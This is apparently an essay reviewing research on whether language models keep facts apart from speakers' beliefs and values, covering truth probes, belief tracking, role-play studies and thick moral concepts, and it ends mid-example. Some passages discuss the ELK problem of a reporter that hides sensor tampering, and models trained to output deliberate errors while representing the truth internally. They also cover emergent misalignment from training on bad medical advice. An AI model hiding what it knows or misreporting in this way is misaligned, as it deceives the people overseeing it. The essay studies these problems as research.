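Some text on the web comes from instruments. If every gardening columnist believed that frost comes with the full moon, a model would have to represent that belief to predict their columns well. To predict a weather station's log of dates and overnight temperatures, it would have to represent the fact that the moon makes no difference. Achieving low loss on both kinds of text therefore favors representing the belief and the fact separately, though the model need not mark either as true. People's beliefs still influence the log somewhat, because somebody chose where to put the station and may have deleted readings that looked wrong.

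The output of computer programs is similar. Most people would say that 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.3, but many programming languages print 0.30000000000000004, because they store these numbers in binary and round them. Programmers paste such results into forum posts when they can't explain them, and the printed digits don't depend on what the programmers expected.

Writers also correct one another. Writers in 1700 recommended bleeding for a fever, and later writers explained why it did harm. A learner that sees both can record the later view. In principle, it could also estimate how often unanimous opinions have been overturned and lower its confidence in today's accordingly. But corrections are also beliefs, and they cover only the errors people have noticed.

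In other ways, text gives a learner less information than the writers' beliefs would. People don't write down most of what they know, and nobody ever knew how many dandelions grew on a particular lawn one morning in 1850. A learner can make a reasonable guess from what it knows about lawns, but it can't recover the number. What people do write down is also selective. Diarists mention the mornings when the weeds are back far more often than those when nothing has changed, so a learner can't reliably tell from diaries how common weeds were in gardens.

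### Does consistency favor the truth?

A learner might be best able to reject errors in its sources when the subject is mathematics, because correct results fit together and most mistakes conflict with other results. In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether a model favors correct answers when its training data contradict themselves. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another all errors in the same type of problem followed one false rule.

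Krestnikov then measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the false ones that his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 percent. The largest of his main networks, with 86 million parameters, modestly favored the correct solution over random errors, giving it 59 percent. The network did not favor the correct solution over errors that followed the consistent false rule, giving it 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when the correct and false solutions were equally long.

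The usual test is whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer. By that test, the same network favored correct answers over random errors 87 percent of the time. Krestnikov shows that this result is misleading, because a model that can't predict which mistake will appear spreads its probability over many of them, so each one is less probable than the correct answer. An earlier version of his paper used this test to argue that models favor whichever system of answers has the shorter description, but he has withdrawn that claim.

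The important factor seems to be whether the model can predict the errors. In a further experiment, the false answers came from the same set of possibilities as before, but a digit in the problem determined which one appeared. For the model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 43 percent under this rule, compared with 55 percent when the errors were random. The model still gave the correct answer more probability than the false one the rule selected, so the drop does not show that it had come to favor the false answers. It may just have become less confident in general.

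Frequency mattered more than truth when the false rule was consistent. The model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of cases when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of cases when 80 percent did. To test ordinary prose, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text similarly showed no preference for the originals.

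These results don't settle how much consistency can help a learner in a larger body of text. For one of Krestnikov's single-rule errors, the correct answer still came out ahead, with 56 percent, and he has no explanation for it. His problems also contained little that a false rule would contradict. In real life, someone who multiplied wrongly would soon disagree with shop receipts and floor plans, and a learner that read all of these might find the true rule more useful. He reports that adding chained checks to the solutions helped against consistent errors, but he didn't measure this with his stricter test.

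### Learning which statements belong together

Researchers have nevertheless found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones on many topics. Nobody labels the training text as true or false, so these directions must come from some pattern in the text. One possible pattern is that some writers are more reliable than others.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable writers resemble one another, for example in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A model can therefore, they suggest, represent these writers as a single truthful persona and use it on topics where it has not seen a particular writer. They define "truthful" by consensus, as consistent with what most experts in a field accept.

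Researchers trained Alpaca, a small assistant model, to give true answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions. On factually unrelated questions, human raters judged 58 percent of its answers truthful, up from 32 percent. Training on ordinary trivia did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned which kind of speaker to imitate, since the training examples contained no facts that would help with the test questions. It could also have learned the shortcut of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

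Joshi and colleagues then built an artificial world to find out what the training data must contain. Several agents wrote equations with invented operators, each with a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some agents usually used the true meanings of all the operators and others usually used the false ones. A small transformer trained on their equations predicted that a new agent who had been truthful with three operators would be truthful with a fourth. In another version, each of the original agents was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group. The transformer then predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the original agent most like that one had been wrong about the fourth operator.

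The researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator counted as true. The transformer could therefore learn from the equations that certain answers go together, but not which set of answers counted as true. The example of the three writers has the same ambiguity, between accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2. Joshi and colleagues also note that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not extend its truthfulness to contexts where the training data contained no true statements.

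*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows that a truth direction can arise without cues from style or the writer's identity. In the paper's artificial data, each text states two facts, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one person. Either both statements are correct, or both are filled in at random. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first statement and use the result to predict the second. This reduces the prediction loss on the second statement by 1 bit if half of the texts are correct, and by 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

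Even this small benefit was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to tell true statements from false ones when 99 percent of the texts were correct. It memorized the facts within its first 1,000 training batches, but a straight-line boundary between true and false statements began to appear in its activations only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network began to give the memorized answer to the second statement a lower probability whenever the first had been false. It detected false statements by averaging its representations of the subject and the stated attribute, which nearly cancel out when they match. A normalization step then turned this difference in size into a difference in direction.

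The theory requires false statements to occur together in real text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite 2,913 news articles in which two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a bridge did not collapse would contain a "certainly false" event without containing a false statement. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which is weaker support than the theory needs.

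Their test on Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, is more persuasive. They had it complete a factual sentence that followed two others. When those two were false, the model gave the correct completion a probability about 4.5 times lower than when they were true. Steering the model from false toward true tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. So false statements lead the model to predict more false statements, and the direction that separates true from false affects its predictions.

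In the artificial data, however, a "true" statement is one that gives the attribute that most often accompanies the subject. If nearly all writers shared an error, the learner would class the error as true and a lone writer's correction as false. It would then treat her correction as evidence that the rest of what she wrote is false too. The direction may also change within a single text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model can come to represent a false answer as factual after a few exchanges.

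## Do trained models keep the facts apart from a speaker's point of view?

When the diarist calls a plant a dandelion but mentions that its stems branch, an informed reader keeps track of both what she thinks the plant is and what it really is. A model would benefit from doing the same if it has to predict her next entry, which depends on her belief, and a botanist's reply, which depends on the actual plant.

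### Testing for separability

To show that the fact and the belief can be read out separately, a researcher needs texts in which they differ. If diarists are right about 95 percent of their plants, a probe that picks up only their beliefs will still match the facts 95 percent of the time, and the researcher can distinguish it from a probe for the facts only in the other 5 percent of cases.

Changing the fact and the speaker's belief separately is a stricter test than reading them separately. If a researcher steers the activations that carry the diarist's belief, her next entry should change but the botanist's reply should not. Steering the activations that carry the fact should change the botanist's reply but not the diarist's entry. Reading two things at different depths of a network, such as the board and the players' skill in the chess model, doesn't by itself show that they can be edited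 independently.

The probe should also work in new contexts, so one fitted to diaries should work on novels, arguments and conversations. If it doesn't, it may be detecting something that correlates with the truth in diaries but not elsewhere, as formality often correlates with age.

### Translating or simulating

Even a probe that passes these tests may not track the facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem for a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people regardless of what was really happening. The model might represent the tampering in order to predict the footage, but the footage would look fine. To extract this information, people could train a reporter, a second system that reads the model's activations and answers their questions about what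 happened.

People must supply the correct answers for training, so it can cover only situations that people can judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well in those situations. A direct translator converts the model's own information about the situation into human terms. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a human simulator, which translates only the observations and infers the rest as a person would. If someone tampers with a camera in a way no viewer would notice, the translator reports the tampering, while the simulator reports that all is well.

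Rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state is not enough to rule out the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage. It would then give answers that vary with the state without translating it, and this could still be simpler and faster than translating.

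Truth probes for language models face the same ambiguity. A probe trained on statements that people labeled true or false might pick up either the model's best information about the world or what a well-informed person would say. The labels can't distinguish the two, because they differ only where well-informed people are wrong, and the labels are wrong in those cases too.

### A barista's false belief

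Stories avoid this problem, because the writer decides both the facts and what each character knows. In a story like those in Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version is followed by a statement that the pitcher contains either almond milk or oat milk. Pairing the two versions with the two statements gives every combination of true or false in fact and true or false in Noor's view, so neither label can be predicted from the other.

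Zhu and his coauthors gave such texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model. They trained a separate probe on each of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was actually true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the character would accept it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

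This is better evidence than it may seem, because Noor's view depends on a combination of facts. She would accept "almond" only if she saw the swap, and "oat" only if she didn't. A linear probe could not work out her view from a head that carried one signal for whether the statement matched the real contents and a separate one for whether she saw the swap, so the network must have done at least part of the combining itself.

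The results of steering were less clear. The researchers asked the model two-choice questions about what characters believed while steering its attention heads in several directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steering of Mistral-7B | Character saw the change | Character missed the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 |
| Toward "true for the character" | 96 | 30 |
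| Away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 |
| Toward "true for the character, false in fact" | 85 | 66 |

Steering the character's view alone had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's strong representation of the true state outweighed it. The direction that worked best changed both readings, and it made answers slightly less accurate when the character was right. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, this joint direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38 percent.

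So the fact and the character's belief could be read separately, but nobody showed that one could be edited without changing the other. None of the three tasks in the main evaluation included a question about what the pitcher really contained, so a successful edit of Noor's belief might also have damaged the model's information about the milk. The joint direction also helped on related tasks. A direction found on questions about beliefs raised Mistral's accuracy from 30 to 40 percent at predicting what a mistaken character would do.

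Representations of other people's beliefs also seem less reliable than representations of the facts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Bortoletto and colleagues on several families of models. The representation of what an all-knowing reader would accept was fairly stable when the prompt changed, but that of a character's belief was sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter. Larger models represented beliefs more reliably, as did models trained to follow instructions. Some of this ability may therefore come from instruction training, not from next-token prediction alone.

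The textbook also cites experiments with stories that resembled the classic false-belief test, except that the character was right. Models sometimes answered as though she were mistaken. They may have recognized the type of story without working out what she had seen.

### Looking up a belief when someone asks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models store the facts of a story once and work out which characters know them when asked a question. A model therefore need not keep a complete picture of the world for each character.

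The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two people, say Bob and Carla, each fill a different container with a drink. The researchers then asked the model what one of the two believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that person had no way of knowing. The researchers studied the model on 80 examples that it answered correctly.

According to the researchers, the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. At the word for each drink, it also gathers the labels of the matching character and container. When a question is about Carla and her container, the model brings their labels to the end of the prompt and uses them to find the right drink. It retrieves that drink's label, "second", and about twenty layers later uses it to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

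They tested this by copying activations from a second story into the original. The original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". The second story had the characters in reverse order and new drinks, and the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the final token's activations from layers beyond 56, the model answered "tea", so those activations already contained the word. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Those activations apparently carried only "the first drink", and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story.

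Some stories also stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. The researchers took the model's representation of that sentence from a story where the character could see and copied it into a story where she couldn't. At layers 10 to 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The edit changed what a character knew without changing the words for the drinks, so it comes closer to passing the editing test than steering Noor's belief did.

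It falls short because these characters are either right or uninformed, never mistaken. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the collection of stories that includes Noor's, where characters do hold false beliefs. They are unsure exactly what information the model retrieves about the character being observed, because stories with only two people aren't enough to determine this.

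If a model looks up a character's beliefs only when it needs them, a probe that reads the activations earlier may miss them. Zhu and his coauthors read Mistral's activations without first asking it a question, so they may have found few heads that carried the character's view partly because of when they took the reading.

### Truth probes that reported Alice's opinion

Outside stories, researchers have tried to find what a model represents as true without telling the probe which statements are true. An influential method from Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions. Each question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimizes the following loss, summed over the questions:

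loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for giving both texts a probability of 1/2. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model's activations, other than its knowledge, would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss by using any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 whenever a question mentions a plant, and do the opposite for all other questions. Both terms would then be zero, although the probe would detect only whether a question mentions a plant. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a probe detects truth. In practice, the probe finds whichever feature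 is most prominent in the activations.

They demonstrated this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the probes distinguished favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. When the researchers added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt, many of the probes learned to detect the added word instead, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

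In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and stated her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes detected Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was favorable. In a separate task of classifying texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's general position but not her opinion of each text. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned her opinion of texts about companies.

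A plot of the activations for the film reviews showed clusters for Alice's opinion, with smaller groups inside them for the reviews' actual sentiment. The model had information about both, but the probes detected Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment they were meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

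Probes trained with correct labels can do better. Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When the output was wrong, probes on the models' middle layers usually still gave the right answer, which shows that a model can represent the correct answer internally while outputting a false one. But the researchers added these errors through further training, and a model may handle such a rule differently from the beliefs of the many writers it learned to predict.

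### Fifteen characters from history

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a historical character changes what a model represents as true. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 false statements the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected.

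They trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts. They then placed each historical statement in a user's message and read the activations at its last token. They calibrated the scale so that 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

The researchers' least intensive ways of inducing a character were to describe him in a prompt or to give the model up to 32 questions and answers about his life. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. A more intensive method, character training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. The model is trained to prefer answers that fit the description, then trained on descriptions of itself that it generated in character.

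For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice. Like the insecure code described earlier, such advice makes some models misbehave well outside the subject of the training, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The main results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

| Training | False statements read by the probe | Change in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | Beliefs of the character's time | +0.05 |
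| Character training | Beliefs of the character's time | +0.124 |
| Bad medical advice | Denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the beliefs of the character's time had a reading of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. The model gave the character's identity in over 98 percent of its answers to questions about who it was, so the small change wasn't due to a failure to adopt the character.

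The figures in the table are not strictly comparable. The misalignment result uses different statements from the others. The paper also describes the +0.124 in two ways, first as a rise in the reading and elsewhere as a gap between the accepted falsehoods and the rejected ones, measured at layer 30. At layer 56 this gap was +0.201, while for ordinary fine-tuning it was within 0.04 of zero. Layer 56 is probably the better guide, because the original model's probe separated true statements from false ones well at that layer when applied to text in chat format, but was no better than chance at layer 30.

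Character prompts instead lowered the probe's readings for all kinds of statement, including true ones. Readings fell less for statements the character would have accepted than for those he would have rejected, but the prompt made neither kind look true. Biographical questions and answers produced a similar gap. On Llama, however, about three quarters of that gap remained when the facts came from other characters' lives, so much of it may reflect a general shift toward the past.

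The researchers also checked whether the models stood by these claims. They put a false statement in the model's previous message, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended 14 percent of the beliefs from the character's time, compared with 65 percent of the statements that were true both then and now. It often withdrew a claim without dropping the character. After character training, the model defended 62 percent of the period beliefs. Its rate of denying modern truths was also 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's.

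The fine-tuned models were also more likely to defend statements with higher probe readings when challenged. The defense rate rose from about 7 percent for statements one standard deviation below the average reading to 27 percent for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, but it suggests that the probe detected something relevant to the models' behavior.

The misaligned Llama model is harder to interpret. It defended 56 percent of false statements, but this figure covers all thirteen categories, while the +0.28 covers only two. The reading rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories and by only 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts. The model also defended falsehoods about ordinary facts at high rates, so its refusal to back down was not a sign that it represented a claim as true.

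Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. As evidence, they report that the truth direction rotated during misalignment training, with its cosine similarity to the original direction falling to 0.58 at layer 56 (1 means no rotation). But character training lowered the similarity further, to 0.40, even though the readings changed less, so rotation doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases.

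The amount of training also matters. Llama's reading for period beliefs rose by 0.17 after training on about 7,000 examples of Ada Lovelace's answers. Misalignment training with the same recipe and number of examples raised the reading for its own set of falsehoods by 0.44. With 4,000 examples, the changes were −0.03 and +0.18, respectively. The finding that ordinary fine-tuning has little effect therefore holds best for small amounts of training.

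### A conversation that inverts the reading

Lampinen and colleagues found much larger changes without any further training. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an assistant model, scripts of conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one script, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

At different points in each script, the researchers added a yes-or-no question followed by "Yes" or "No", and read the activations at that answer. They measured the margin, which is the probe's factuality score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A negative margin means the wrong answer scored as more factual.

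They first tried this with a prompt telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every true answer. The margin turned negative within a few exchanges, so the direction they had found might have represented which answer was appropriate in the conversation. For the main experiments, they fitted a new direction to examples with and without this prompt, so that it had to pick out the facts in both.

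Even this direction became unreliable over the conversations. The margin stayed positive on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78 percent to 0 on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

The shift depended on the role the model was playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers reversed part of the shift.

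Stories that the model wrote at the user's request changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed them, and one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test changed them somewhat more. The representations therefore seem to depend less on what the preceding text describes than on whether the model has been speaking in that role. This also makes it unlikely that the conversations replaced the model's general information about the world.

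The Gemma model with 12 billion parameters showed similar inversions, but the one with 4 billion changed little. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may simply be worse at processing long contexts.

Context also changed the effect of steering. Steering along one direction made the model answer "Yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation, but "No" more often after the chakra conversation. After the conversation about consciousness, steering still had roughly its original effect. The researchers edited activations before the answer, so these results don't show whether the factuality direction at the answer itself has any effect.

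### Do the two results conflict?

One study finds that role-play barely changes a model's truth readings, and the other finds that it can reverse them. The studies used different models and different methods, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

Sturgeon and his coauthors described characters to models or fine-tuned models on the characters' answers, whereas the Gemma scripts showed the model making claims about the same topic as the later questions. The Darwin prompt gave his identity and the limits of his knowledge, but it did not include several exchanges in which he defended the aether. Sturgeon's team also had models defend period beliefs under challenge, but they measured only the replies, not how the probe readings changed during the exchange.

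The questions also differ. "Do you experience qualia?" asks whether the speaker has conscious experiences, while Sturgeon's statements avoided the first person and were about the world. If the conversation has established a conscious character as the speaker, "Yes" may be the right answer for that character, even if the model's information about language models hasn't changed. People also dispute whether "No" is the factual answer for real models. The chakra conversation is a better comparison, since the researchers chose it partly because its answers were less ambiguous.

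The position of the readout is a weaker explanation. The Gemma readings came from an answer in the model's own turn, while the historical readings came from statements in the user's turn. But Sturgeon and his coauthors also scored statements in the model's turn and report no significant change in their results. A direct test would have Llama defend the aether over a long conversation and then apply both readouts. For now, the results are compatible with a model that keeps the facts fairly stable under a brief character description but not on a topic it has argued about at length.

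### What a truth probe may be measuring

A truth probe might be measuring how likely a statement is to appear in text. True statements about everyday facts are often more common than false ones, and a belief of Darwin's time may appear in many old books. The probe could also be measuring how well a statement fits the preceding conversation, or which answer the current speaker should give. The opposite-day result is direct evidence that probes measure the speaker's expected answer, at least when they are trained only on ordinary prompts. Sturgeon and his coauthors accept that their probes might track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

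They argue that their probes were at least not tracking what the character would say. A separate probe distinguished, with 95 percent accuracy, the falsehoods a character would accept from those he would reject, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This fits the idea that the model represents a person's outlook separately from the facts, but it is not strong evidence, because two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly perpendicular. The prompt used to generate the rejected falsehoods also asked for invented events and errors that people had already debunked by the character's time, so the probe may have learned to recognize these kinds of statement without representing the character's outlook.

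For the misaligned models, some of the statements may not have a factual truth value. Some of the falsehoods deny that atrocities took place, but others praise those responsible or claim that torture is legitimate. A higher reading for a denial could reflect a change in the model's information about history, whereas for praise it could reflect a change in the model's values or in the kind of speaker it is predicting.

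Even the clearest historical cases don't distinguish the translator from the simulator, because the researchers labeled statements according to the modern consensus. Their probes can distinguish Darwin's beliefs from what informed people believe today, but they would give the same readings whether the model represented the facts or only today's informed opinion. To tell which it represents, a researcher would need cases in which the consensus is wrong and the model has evidence of this from another source, such as an instrument's log. The researcher would also have to know that the log is right when most of the people who wrote the training text did not.

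## Can concepts shaped by human interests be split into facts and interests?

Light travels without an aether regardless of what Darwin thought, so a probe could in principle separate that fact from his opinion. "Dandelions are weeds" is harder to handle this way, because its truth depends partly on what people want. To separate facts from viewpoints, a model would have to split the concept of a weed into what the plants are like and what people want from them.

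### Promises, weeds and unrecorded mosses

Some concepts are themselves about people's minds and values. *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* lists "promise", "treachery" and "gratitude" among the philosopher Bernard Williams's examples of concepts that both describe and evaluate. If a woman tells her neighbor that she will water his tomatoes, whether she has promised depends on what the two of them take her words to commit her to. Without those commitments and expectations, her words are only sounds, so nobody can remove the human part of the concept and still have a promise. Work on natural latents has so far addressed such cases very little. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 post about that theory, criticizes the work for using dogs and gases as its standard examples, and very rarely "friendship" or "goodness".

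Other concepts group non-human things by human purposes, as "weed" does. A commenter on the post suspects that "chair" is another. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats look very different, and perhaps all they have in common is that one person can sit on them. Another commenter adds "pest" and "contamination", whose definitions include a judgment that the thing is bad.

Human interests also influence which neutral facts people write down. Gardening books describe in detail when roses flower, but few people have recorded when the moss on the garden wall releases its spores. Even if every sentence about the roses is true regardless of what anyone wants, a model trained on those books will draw finer distinctions among roses than among mosses. Analyzing the concept "rose" won't remove this influence, because it comes from what people didn't write down.

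### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers contrast thick concepts such as "cruel" with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate an act but barely describe it. A simple way to split a thick concept is into a neutral description and an attitude toward whatever fits it. On this analysis, to call an act cruel is to say that it causes deep suffering and to condemn it for that.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that concepts shaped by human interests can't always be split into facts and interests. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs his argument about an outsider who observes a community without trying to make sense of its values. If the community's word for some virtue splits into a neutral description and an attitude, the outsider could learn the description alone and then "predict applications and withholdings" of the word in new cases as well as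 any member. McDowell finds this implausible for at least some words, and concludes that no neutral description covers exactly the same cases as those words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "lewd". An outsider who couldn't even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind this word could still hear which displays people call lewd and which they don't. Many philosophers doubt that he could find a neutral pattern in these examples that would let him classify new ones. "Dishonest" may work similarly. An ambush in wartime deceives the enemy, but people hesitate to call it dishonest. One commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* says this is because the word implies that the behavior is bad, and an ambush sometimes isn't.

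Like McDowell's outsider, a language model must predict when people will use a word. If McDowell is right, a model that predicts "lewd" well in new cases must carry information about the outlook behind the word. But a language model has more evidence than the outsider seems to have, because its training text contains the word alongside the community's praise, complaints and reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that McDowell's argument only rules out a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases as the word. A concept could lack such a description and still consist of separate parts, as long as the evaluative part helps determine which cases the concept covers. So the argument also doesn't show that information about the outlook is inseparable from information about the acts.

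R. M. Hare, one of the philosophers McDowell was criticizing, replied that he could easily do what the outsider supposedly can't. A hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness could notice that a newcomer's qualities resemble those that others call kind, and predict that they will call the newcomer kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes these qualities have a neutral description, which is the point in dispute. Besides a description, the observer's prediction relies on his confidence that other people will admire kindness, so he has a model of their attitudes even though he doesn't share them.

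### Blackburn on "funny" and "frugal"

Simon Blackburn, like Hare, thinks moral judgments express attitudes, but he accepts more of McDowell's argument. According to Blomberg, Blackburn sees no reason to expect everything people find funny to share a neutral feature. In his view, people can still use the word "funny" consistently, as long as it worries them when they react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between the cases. He thinks "cruel" and "courageous" are more regular than "funny", because each describes a recognizable range of behavior.

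Suppose a model is predicting the transcript of a comedy show, including where the audience laughs. If Blackburn is right, there may be no compact rule for predicting the laughs from a neutral description of the jokes, but a neural network doesn't need one. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued in 1998 that networks of this general type show how it is at least possible for a creature to master a concept whose cases have no neutral feature in common. But a network that had only fitted an irregular boundary between past jokes that got laughs and those that didn't would probably fail on a new style of joke. It would do better if it had also learned something about what amuses the audience.

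Blackburn has also argued that most supposedly thick concepts are purely descriptive, and that the evaluation comes from how people use the words. "Frugal" is often praise, but it is a criticism of someone who has invited guests to dinner. If this is right, a model will predict ordinary text better if it represents the description and the evaluation separately. A model that always predicted approval after "frugal" would be wrong about what the dinner guests write next.

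### An evaluation inside the description

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that nobody can tell which acts a thick concept covers without making evaluations, but they argue that the concept can still be split. For example, its description may be incomplete. On their analysis, someone who calls a distribution of goods "just" is saying that some property of it, as a distribution, makes it good, without specifying which property. One person may think the property is equality, and another that it is proportion to merit. They share a concept of justice but apply it to different distributions.

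Alternatively, the description may itself contain an evaluation. On this analysis, courage involves accepting harm for goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they died to preserve Greek civilization, while someone who risks his life to keep a nickel from a robber is only foolhardy. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to judge what is worth dying for, but that judgment is about the value of Greek civilization and nickels, and it also matters in situations that don't call for courage.

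Elstein and Hurka analyze cruelty in the same way, in reply to Hilary Putnam. Putnam had pointed out that surgeons before anesthesia caused great pain but weren't normally cruel. He also argued that debauching a young person to prevent her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty is causing something bad, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, and wasting a great talent is bad even if it doesn't hurt.

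On this account, a model could predict whether a writer will call a slug trap cruel by combining information about what the trap does, why the gardener set it, and whether the writer thinks it is bad for a slug to suffer. The prediction doesn't require information about whether the suffering really is bad. The writer's view of slug suffering would also help the model predict whether she will call a neighbor who rescues slugs kind.

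A researcher could test this by steering a model's estimate of how much the writer cares about slugs. If the model splits the concepts as Elstein and Hurka do, its predictions of "cruel", "callous" and "kind" should change together, while its predictions about how the trap works should stay the same. If each concept is instead an indivisible blend, there is less reason to expect those three predictions to change together.

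The results could be hard to interpret, because *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate different kinds of good. A change in one word might then spread to others because of this conflation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretraining already gives models moral categories organized much as people organize them, but this doesn't settle whether the categories are blends or combinations of facts and interests.

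### Williams's observer

Williams agreed with McDowell that a neutral description may not be available, but added that an insightful observer can learn to anticipate how a community uses a word without sharing its values. The observer must still grasp the word's "evaluative point" in imagination. Blomberg finds it unclear what this means if it involves neither accepting the evaluation nor finding a neutral equivalent for the word.

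Suppose a base model predicts that a Victorian moralist will call a dance "lewd". In the next document, it predicts that a modern critic will avoid the word or put it in quotation marks, as people who reject the moralist's sexual morality often do. A model that could apply only the moralist's values would be wrong about the critic. If the base model predicts both writers well, it can represent the moralist's outlook without applying it to everyone. It would then resemble Williams's observer and would not need to hold any values itself.

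### Fifty gardeners and a thousand plants

Whether a network splits a concept into facts and interests depends partly on whether doing so helps it predict its training text. Suppose 50 gardeners each say which of 1,000 plants are weeds, and they often disagree. A network could store their verdicts in a table with 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 entries.

Now suppose that the verdicts depend on ten traits of each plant, such as its height and how fast it spreads, and on how much each gardener objects to each trait. Gardener g calls plant p a weed if

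Σₖ (g's objection to trait k) × (amount of trait k in p) > 0.

Ten traits for each of 1,000 plants make 10,000 numbers, and ten preferences for each of 50 gardeners make another 500. The split therefore reproduces the whole table with 10,500 numbers.

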